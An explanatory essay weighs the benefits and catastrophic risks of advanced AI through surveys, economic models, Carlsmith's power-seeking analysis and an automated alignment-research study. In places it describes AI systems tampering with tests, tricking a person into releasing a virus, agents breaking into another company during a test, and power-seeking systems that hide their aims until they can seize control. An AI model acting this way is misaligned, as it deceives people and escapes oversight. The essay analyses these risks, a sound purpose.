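# Can advanced AI bring large benefits without catastrophe? The case for cooperation between AI developers and governments, and the objections

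## What is the disagreement about?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means systems that match or exceed skilled people at most intellectual work, including systems nobody has built yet. One such system could do the jobs of an accountant, a programmer and a research chemist about as well as good people in each trade. Many people who build or study AI expect great scientific and economic gains from it, and many of them also think it could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over the future, or deaths in the many millions. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much that depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make.

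### Terms, and the routes to catastrophe

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. It would out-research the best chemists and also out-negotiate the best diplomats. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" for AI in general, which muddies the word.)

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers train these systems on data and reward good results rather than writing in the goals directly. If a developer rewards a coding system whenever its program passes a set of tests, the system may learn to tamper with the tests. Examining a system's internal workings does not yet show conclusively what it has learned. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim review by a panel of experts, found that researchers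 could not explain in human terms how general-purpose models reach their outputs, and that no existing technique gave a quantitative guarantee of safety.

Loss of control happens when AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, gives an example in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*: a much smarter successor to today's chatbots tricks a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Misuse happens when people use an obedient AI to cause harm, such as when a terrorist group asks it for help with the same virus. War between states could become catastrophic if two armies handed targeting and retaliation to automated systems and an accident then escalated before any officer could intervene. Seizure of power becomes easier when AI does the work of soldiers,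 police and civil servants, because a ruler no longer needs their cooperation and may become impossible to remove.

These routes overlap. For example, a government that fears losing a war has a reason to deploy systems it does not fully control. It is also unclear whether a lasting human dictatorship belongs in the same category as extinction, and respondents to the best-known survey question on the subject have to decide that for themselves.

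### Three claims

Public argument tends to run together three quite different claims.

The most pessimistic view is that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, take this view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the book as arguing that nothing stops AI progress at the human level, that the goals instilled by training will not continue to control a system's behaviour once it can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a neural network that was grown rather than designed.

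A more moderate claim is that the probability depends on how people build and govern AI. The interim report of 2024 states, "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable." Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded AI Safety Connect, a forum for governments and AI companies, takes the same view in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times). He starts from an estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity and asks what would raise the remaining 80 to 90 percent chance of survival.

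Others think catastrophe is improbable on any likely path. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, is usually cited for this view. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01 percent and Yudkowsky's as above 95 percent. The exact figures are unreliable because the list draws on secondary compilations, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Some critics dispute the argument for catastrophe without offering a low probability of their own. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon with a second doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a design for a lethal virus is a long way from a working virus, because sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that nobody could prove the extinction forecasts wrong. Her objection counts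 against a confident estimate of 0.01 percent as well as one of 95 percent.

Much of the confusion arises because Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. They think people can still avoid catastrophe by not building advanced AI. They agree with moderates like Miailhe that human choices matter, but disagree about whether building it carefully can prevent catastrophe. Someone who shares LeCun's low estimate of the risk disagrees with both for a different reason, since extra caution adds very little safety if there was little danger already.

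### What a stated probability means

Researchers use the shorthand "p(doom)" for the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe. It is a degree of belief, because there are no past superintelligences from which to measure a frequency. A person who says 10 percent thinks, given what they know today, that a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

Two people can give almost the same p(doom), their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, for very different reasons. Suppose Anna thinks developers are equally likely to be careful or to race, and puts the risk at 2 percent if they are careful and 18 percent if they race. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 10 percent, and she will want to focus on making developers careful. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 95 percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, but only about a 10 percent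 chance that anyone manages to build it in the period he is considering. His estimate is 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 percent, and he will want to keep the chance of anyone building it from growing.

The period an estimate covers matters too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). The estimate that Miailhe started from, 10 to 20 percent within thirty years, belongs to Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. If the yearly risk were constant, 10 percent in ten years would mean about 27 percent over thirty, so Hubinger's minimum is higher than Hinton's maximum. A constant risk is a simplification, since the danger presumably changes as systems grow more capable.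 Hinton has since moved closer to Hubinger. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he also said in the interview, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

Figures of this kind change as people repeat them. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period by about six years.

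"Catastrophe" can also refer to a less severe event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10 percent probability of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. A financial loss of that size is far less severe than extinction. When the experts assumed practical countermeasures, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, so this panel, at least, thought that governance makes a large difference.

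### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but it collected the answers in December 2024, before the events of 2026.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a survey by AI Impacts, which wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after screening. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The mean answer was 18.3 percent. The median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 respondents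 in all, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

A mean so far above the median suggests that a minority gave very high estimates, and the earlier data show how widely the answers varied. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the 1,321 answers to that round's main question and found that the middle 90 percent ran from 0 to 70 percent. "Researchers say 10 percent" is therefore a poor summary of either round. Kauk also put the question to 241 AI models, whose answers clustered around 10 percent far more tightly than the humans' had. He thinks the models were probably repeating published polls, so their agreement adds no independent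 evidence.

Respondents disagree on policy despite fears of the worst outcome. In the latest round, 72 percent wanted more AI safety research. But when asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose faster, 29 percent the current speed and 34 percent slower. Other risks also worried more of them than extinction did. Portfolio reports that 83 percent saw cause for substantial or extreme concern in AI-made false information, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals.

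### What the surveys can and cannot show

People who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) polled the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, and the median answer before the talk was between 40 and 60 percent. AI Impacts has a decent reply for its own sample. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitations do not mention risk, and in 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent. Selection could still distort the result in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents staff at the companies building the most capable models, because those companies now publish less.

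The objection about framing is harder to dismiss. Commenting on the 2023 round in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argued that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. A separate study described in the FAQ gives his worry some experimental support. Respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower. AI Impacts answers that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who have not. These are fair points, but a method whose results can change by a factor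 of a million is not precise.

Nobody can check these forecasts against a track record either, since the event is unprecedented. The nearest available test is consistency, and the respondents do badly on it. They gave even odds that by 2042 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly equivalent, they gave even odds by 2098, 56 years later.

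The surveys are therefore weak evidence of what will happen, though they are good evidence of what researchers believe. They show that some people who work on AI take the danger seriously, which others used to deny with confidence.

### Where capabilities stand, and how politics took notice

During 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, became reliable enough to answer email, edit documents and make sales calls, though the Los Angeles Times noted in September that they were still prone to errors. On 6 October OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a collection of mathematical manuscripts titled "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". The mathematician Klainerman (2026) noted in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that OpenAI had promised further releases.

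Specialists disagree about how fast progress will continue. The nearest thing to a common reference is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of existing research chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Several governments support the project but do not necessarily share its conclusions. Its interim predecessor of 2024 called the future path of general-purpose AI "remarkably uncertain", and forecasts in polls have varied widely. In the AI Impacts survey of 2016, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2061; in the latest survey, that date was 2042. The size of the shift depends on which poll one starts from, since *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers also disagreed in a small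 poll of 103 that Cybernews conducted in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22 percent thought that AI at the level of a well-trained human across a wide range of tasks already existed, while 52 percent thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

Within about three and a half years, the danger went from a subject of open letters to a subject of proposals in Congress. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI scientists, along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement, quoted by Time, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Attention then shifted mostly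 to economic hopes and fears until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By "self-improving" he meant AI that helps to build its own more capable successors. Hubinger backed him with the estimate of more than 10 percent. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and Senator Bernie Sanders had asked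 his colleagues to meet about the danger. The proposals before Congress that month included a permanent ban on superintelligence.

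## How large could the benefits be, and what has been gained so far?

Dario Amodei, who called for slower AI development in September 2026, also wrote the best-known argument for very large benefits. In an October 2024 essay, he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in high estimates, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for readers to see where it could fail. Most economists who have calculated the effect on the whole economy estimate much smaller gains, and the smallest would be hard to notice.

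### Amodei's argument

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei starts from a hypothetical system he calls "powerful AI". It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer or tell people which experiments to run.

Training such a system takes a huge number of chips, which the developer can then use to run copies of it. Amodei expected that by about 2027 the largest clusters could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could work on separate problems or divide one problem between them.

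To estimate what this country could achieve, Amodei borrows from economics and considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more you get by adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. An air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Likewise, extra intelligence helps a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others, depending on what else is scarce.

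He grants that AI would still face several limits. Cells take days to grow, and one experiment often has to wait for the results of another. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, institutions and habits change slowly, and AI can't break the laws of physics. He thinks AI would gradually find ways around many of these limits, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

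Amodei expects high returns in biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks these discoveries depend more on talent than on money or waiting time, because the same few researchers often make several of them and some could have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many AI systems could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, since experiments need a minimum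 amount of time and repetition.

If he is right, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. He is less confident about poverty, because economic growth depends on institutions and levels of corruption as well as knowledge. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

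The weakest step in Amodei's argument is from more discoveries to faster progress. Suppose the big discoveries account for half of progress and AI makes them ten times as often, while everything else continues as before. If the two halves add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. But suppose they are stages of the same project, such as finding a new method and then testing treatments that use it, and each stage initially takes half the total time. Speeding up only the first stage tenfold makes the project 1.8 times as fast. Amodei's argument depends on the rest of biology speeding up too, and he believes it would, because the AI he describes would also design and run the experiments. The CRISPR example is also easier to appreciate in hindsight, since nobody in the 1980s knew which oddity in bacteria would matter.

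Clinical trials are an obvious bottleneck for progress. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and researchers need big studies to detect a small effect. A drug that works very well needs a smaller trial, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. Still, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says a drug candidate typically takes 7 to 8 years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and warns that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it.

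Amodei's most recent wording is more ambitious than his original. His 2024 essay counts 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, whereas *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years". That leaves very little time for an ordinary approval process.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in 2024 and published it in a journal the following year as *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on single tasks to the productivity of a whole economy. For example, if billing makes up 1 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper, the economy becomes about 0.1 percent more productive.

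Acemoglu therefore multiplied three numbers. AI could affect about 20 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value. Firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years. They would save about 14.4 percent of the cost of each automated task. Since 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

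Acemoglu's inputs describe AI as it stood around 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and they now look low. Doubling all three would make the gain eight times as large, or about 5.3 percent over ten years, which is still far less than Amodei describes. Acemoglu's bigger assumption is in his method, which counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks and so leaves out any gain from AI that makes scientific discoveries or speeds up research.

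*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews the estimates other economists have made since. Aghion and Bunel used similar data on which tasks AI can do but different assumptions about adoption and profitability, and estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. An OECD team estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for labour productivity in the countries most open to AI. Arnon's estimate, from a Wharton business school budget model, was closer to Acemoglu's, with the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035 and 3.7 percent larger by 2075.

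One extra percentage point of growth a year makes an economy about 10 percent larger after a decade. By most of these estimates, then, AI falls between a minor improvement and a major technology of the ordinary kind. Aghion and Bunel say the gains they estimate would probably fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

### If AI does the research

Much higher growth becomes possible if AI can improve the technology that produces growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the shortest feedback loop of this kind, in which AI systems that are good at AI research help build better systems, which then add more research capacity. The paper also identifies two constraints that slow the loop, the need for computing power to run experiments and the need for training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a slower loop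 through the economy, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra income pays for more computing power. A single AI company can already do this by spending its growing revenue on chips, even if national growth hardly changes.

In theory these loops can produce what economists call explosive growth, far faster than any in recent history. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who gave such growth roughly even odds of happening by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

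Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain why the acceleration could still be slow. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, much like links in a chain. Their formula for total output Y is

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task i, αᵢ is the task's weight, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below 1, so tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

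For example, if σ is ½, the formula becomes Y = 1/(Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ). Suppose there are ten tasks of equal weight, each with an output of 1, so total output is 1. If AI makes one task infinitely productive, total output rises only to 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If AI does the same for nine of the tasks, total output rises to 10, where the remaining task limits it. Growth becomes explosive only when AI takes over that task too.

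Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to American data. They found that automation had driven most past growth, and that private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. They then used the model to project future growth, assuming that automation speeds up the search for new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060. These results are preliminary, and the historical estimates rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

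Their model and Amodei's essay overlap despite their different headline numbers. Jones and Tonetti cite Amodei for the view that bottlenecks may limit growth even when AI automates research, and Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, opens a paper with Amodei's passage on the marginal returns to intelligence. They all accept that bottlenecks exist but disagree about how quickly AI would get around them.

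A survey supports this reading. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public about growth. The median respondent in each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5 percent a year, somewhat above official forecasts. The researchers also described a world in 2030 in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and finishes years of research in months or even days. Under that assumption, economists raised their growth forecast only to 3.5 percent. The experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. So even a clear demonstration of superhuman AI might not settle the argument.

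The economists may be relying too much on history, since no earlier technology could do research by itself. Amodei, however, was describing a system that nobody had yet built. In 2024 he also expected AI that builds better AI to have a smaller effect than people might imagine. By September 2026 he thought it was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer.

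Bottlenecks may not slow the dangers in the same way. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that an economy needs nearly all its links automated before growth takes off, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Someone could use an AI that excels only at writing software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Gains in science so far

The clearest scientific gain came from AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers had worked on this problem for decades, and AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Amodei treats it as proof of principle but admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow field. It makes one step of biological research much faster, but drug developers still have to find out what a molecule does in a patient.

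Mathematics is a better early test for general-purpose AI because most of Amodei's limits are absent. Proving a theorem doesn't require waiting for cells to grow or for regulatory approval. The manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 fit that pattern, though a proof is reliable only after someone has checked it. Success in mathematics would show that AI can reason its way to new results, but it would be little evidence of how quickly the same AI could cure a disease.

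The prediction about medicine is therefore still unconfirmed. A shortage of AI-designed cures in 2026 would be only weak evidence against it, because approval takes so long. A run of new drugs with unusually large effects in trials would be an early sign in its favour.

### Gains in the economy so far

American productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. In the latest quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent while hours worked barely rose.

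AI may have contributed, but these figures cannot show how much. The faster average begins three years before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot explain all of it. Quarterly numbers are also noisy. The Bureau raised its estimate of second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent, a revision about ten times as large as the yearly effect Acemoglu predicted. Indeed Hiring Lab's *Q2 Productivity and Costs Release* (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible cause, along with ordinary efficiency gains and better use of existing staff. In Indeed's survey, 70 percent of economists expected AI to give productivity a modest-to-moderate boost over the next three years, and 4 percent expected a transformative one.

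AI does the most work in software. Amodei says that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. This is a company's claim about its own industry, and it measures only how much of the code AI writes. Customers gain only if the extra code leads to better or cheaper products. By Jones and Tonetti's reasoning, much of that code will have to wait for work that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works.

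The evidence on jobs is mixed as well. Karger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that compared American occupations by how much of their work AI can do. After generative AI spread, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most affected occupations fell by 13 percent relative to other workers. Older workers saw little change. Wages in the affected jobs rose, which is consistent with firms keeping a smaller, more experienced staff.

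Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. They checked whether it was larger at firms that had adopted generative AI, as it should be if AI caused it, and found no clear link. Falling demand or other changes in hiring could therefore explain at least part of the pattern. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of American occupations had stayed broadly stable. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) also reports weaker employment growth for entry-level workers, but it cites Brynjolfsson's team, so it does not add independent evidence. Young people in some occupations are probably finding it harder to get work, but it is not yet clear how much of this AI has caused.

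### Who receives the gains

The Tribune reports that labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose 1.0 percent over the year, about half as fast as productivity. This does not prove that AI is responsible, but it means workers should not assume they will receive a proportional share of any gains from AI.

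In *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's economists, working with Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, model the American economy in 2030 under three sets of assumptions. In the modest scenario, AI matters about as much as the internet did, and GDP is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher. AI can do half of all knowledge work, though firms don't use it for all of that work. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32.4 percent higher because AI does nearly all knowledge tasks by itself, which would probably require AI that improves its own successors.

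Multiplying each GDP figure by the shares in the model shows where the money goes:

| Scenario for 2030 | GDP | Paid to workers | Paid to owners of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | $20.3 trillion | $13.8 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $15.9 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion | $24.3 trillion |

Workers as a group earn about 20 trillion dollars in every scenario. The extreme economy is 10 trillion dollars larger than the modest one, and owners of capital receive all of the difference. Builders and nurses earn more because demand for their work rises, while pay for knowledge workers falls by more than 10 percent. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that unemployment reaches nearly 12 percent in the extreme scenario and that white-collar employment falls by more than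 20 percent.

These scenarios show what follows from certain assumptions but do not predict which will hold. Some outside economists who reviewed the work thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model measures what the economy can produce, but not whether people who have lost their incomes could still buy it. The outcome could therefore be worse for owners as well as workers.

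In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries about an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He proposes incentives for firms to keep their staff and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, a basic income that governments could fund by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains. About 72 percent of the economists in the Karger survey supported retraining for workers affected by AI, while 37 percent supported a universal basic income. Retraining could help a programmer become an electrician, but it would do little about the income that moves from workers to owners.

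## Why might catastrophe be avoidable?

The case for building advanced AI also needs a reason to think people can prevent a catastrophe, since the gains are worth having only if people survive to enjoy them. The usual reason is that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI.

### Two versions of the argument

Amodei gives the more confident version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on particular decisions, unlike people he recalls who talked about building AI as though it meant rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether a criminal can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can inspect its internal workings, and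 whether the company is willing (or legally required) to hold the model back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

The risk clearly depends on people's choices. A developer that tests for a dangerous flaw is safer than one that doesn't, and even Yudkowsky and Soares think people can avoid disaster by choosing not to build advanced AI. But to show that the risk can become very small, Amodei would need evidence that safeguards work on systems smarter than the people testing them. He also has a stake in the answer. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but stopping would mean giving up the company's business.

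In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio sees "a good chance that humanity could benefit immensely" if people solve two problems. The first is the technical problem of control, which is how to make a very capable AI do what its developers intend. The second is the political problem of coordination, which is how to stop any person, company or government from abusing such an AI, and how to keep a careless developer anywhere in the world from losing control of one.

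Solving only the technical problem of control or only the political problem of cooperation would not be enough. If engineers found a reliable method of control but politics stayed as it is, a dictator could use an obedient superintelligence to stay in power forever. If all countries cooperated perfectly but nobody had found a method of control, they could keep people safe by agreeing not to build anything dangerous, but they would give up whatever benefits only superintelligence can bring.

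Bengio thought the world had solved neither problem, and that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intended. This is his main difference from Amodei. Both say that choices matter, but developers can't use a safeguard that nobody has invented yet.

### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke one route to catastrophe into six steps. He considered AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as hacking or scientific research. Such a system might acquire money, computing power or influence in ways its designers never intended, because these help with whatever goal it has.

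Each probability in this table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
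| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5 percent, though he asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly.

If researchers find better ways to align AI, so that the probability of step 3 falls from 40 to 20 percent, the total halves from 5.1 to 2.6 percent. Halving any other step would do the same, because the total is the product of the steps' probabilities. Halving steps 3, 4 and 5 together brings the total down to 0.6 percent. But if alignment is harder than Carlsmith thought and step 3 is 80 percent, the total doubles to 10.3 percent.

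Some steps are easier to change than others. No safety policy will do much about step 6, which is mostly a question of what people value. Alignment research, caution about deploying systems, and quick reactions when something goes wrong can all affect steps 3 to 5. One decision can also change several steps. For example, a law requiring developers to test for power-seeking before release would encourage safer designs and keep some dangerous systems out of use.

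A reader in late 2026 may think that steps 1 and 2 are nearly certain. Setting both to 100 percent and keeping the other steps unchanged gives an overall estimate of 9.9 percent. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022.

His method has a well-known weakness, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so the total tends to shrink as steps are added. Someone who gives every step 80 percent reaches 26 percent after six steps and 11 percent after ten, even if the ten steps describe the same events in more detail. It is also hard to estimate a later step as if the earlier ones had already happened. If rogue AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, the world's defences must have failed badly, so perhaps step 5 should be 60 percent instead of 40. If step 3 should be 60 percent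 too, the total is 11.6 percent. A catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips one of the steps.

Carlsmith accepts the last point. He calls his figure a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two to cover other routes. To reduce the other biases, he rewrote the argument with fewer steps and also as a case that things will go well, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also replies that an argument with only one or two steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do require many conditions.

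The objection is a good reason to think 5 percent is too low, but it doesn't weaken the claim that choices matter. If the right estimate is 12 percent, halving the probability of one step still lowers it to 6 percent.

Carlsmith thinks early failures could help people avoid later ones. If AI systems steal money or seize some infrastructure and people manage to stop them, he expects product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. For example, nuclear accidents led countries like the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have held back from human cloning. But he says this kind of correction could fail if AI improves too quickly for anyone to react, especially if AI systems do much of the research. Safe systems might also cost more or perform worse, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years, until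 seizing power is worth the risk. Pessimists add that people may not survive the first serious failure.

### Finding and fixing failures

Developers can already find some alignment failures and train them away, which is one reason to expect progress on step 3. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work themselves. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner work.

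The study covered ten failures, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying a disguised harmful request (a jailbreak). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small, publicly available model. Each agent read the relevant research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again.

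The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a model gives honest answers 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards, the method has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The program combined the scores from three to five such tests by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the score on only one. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

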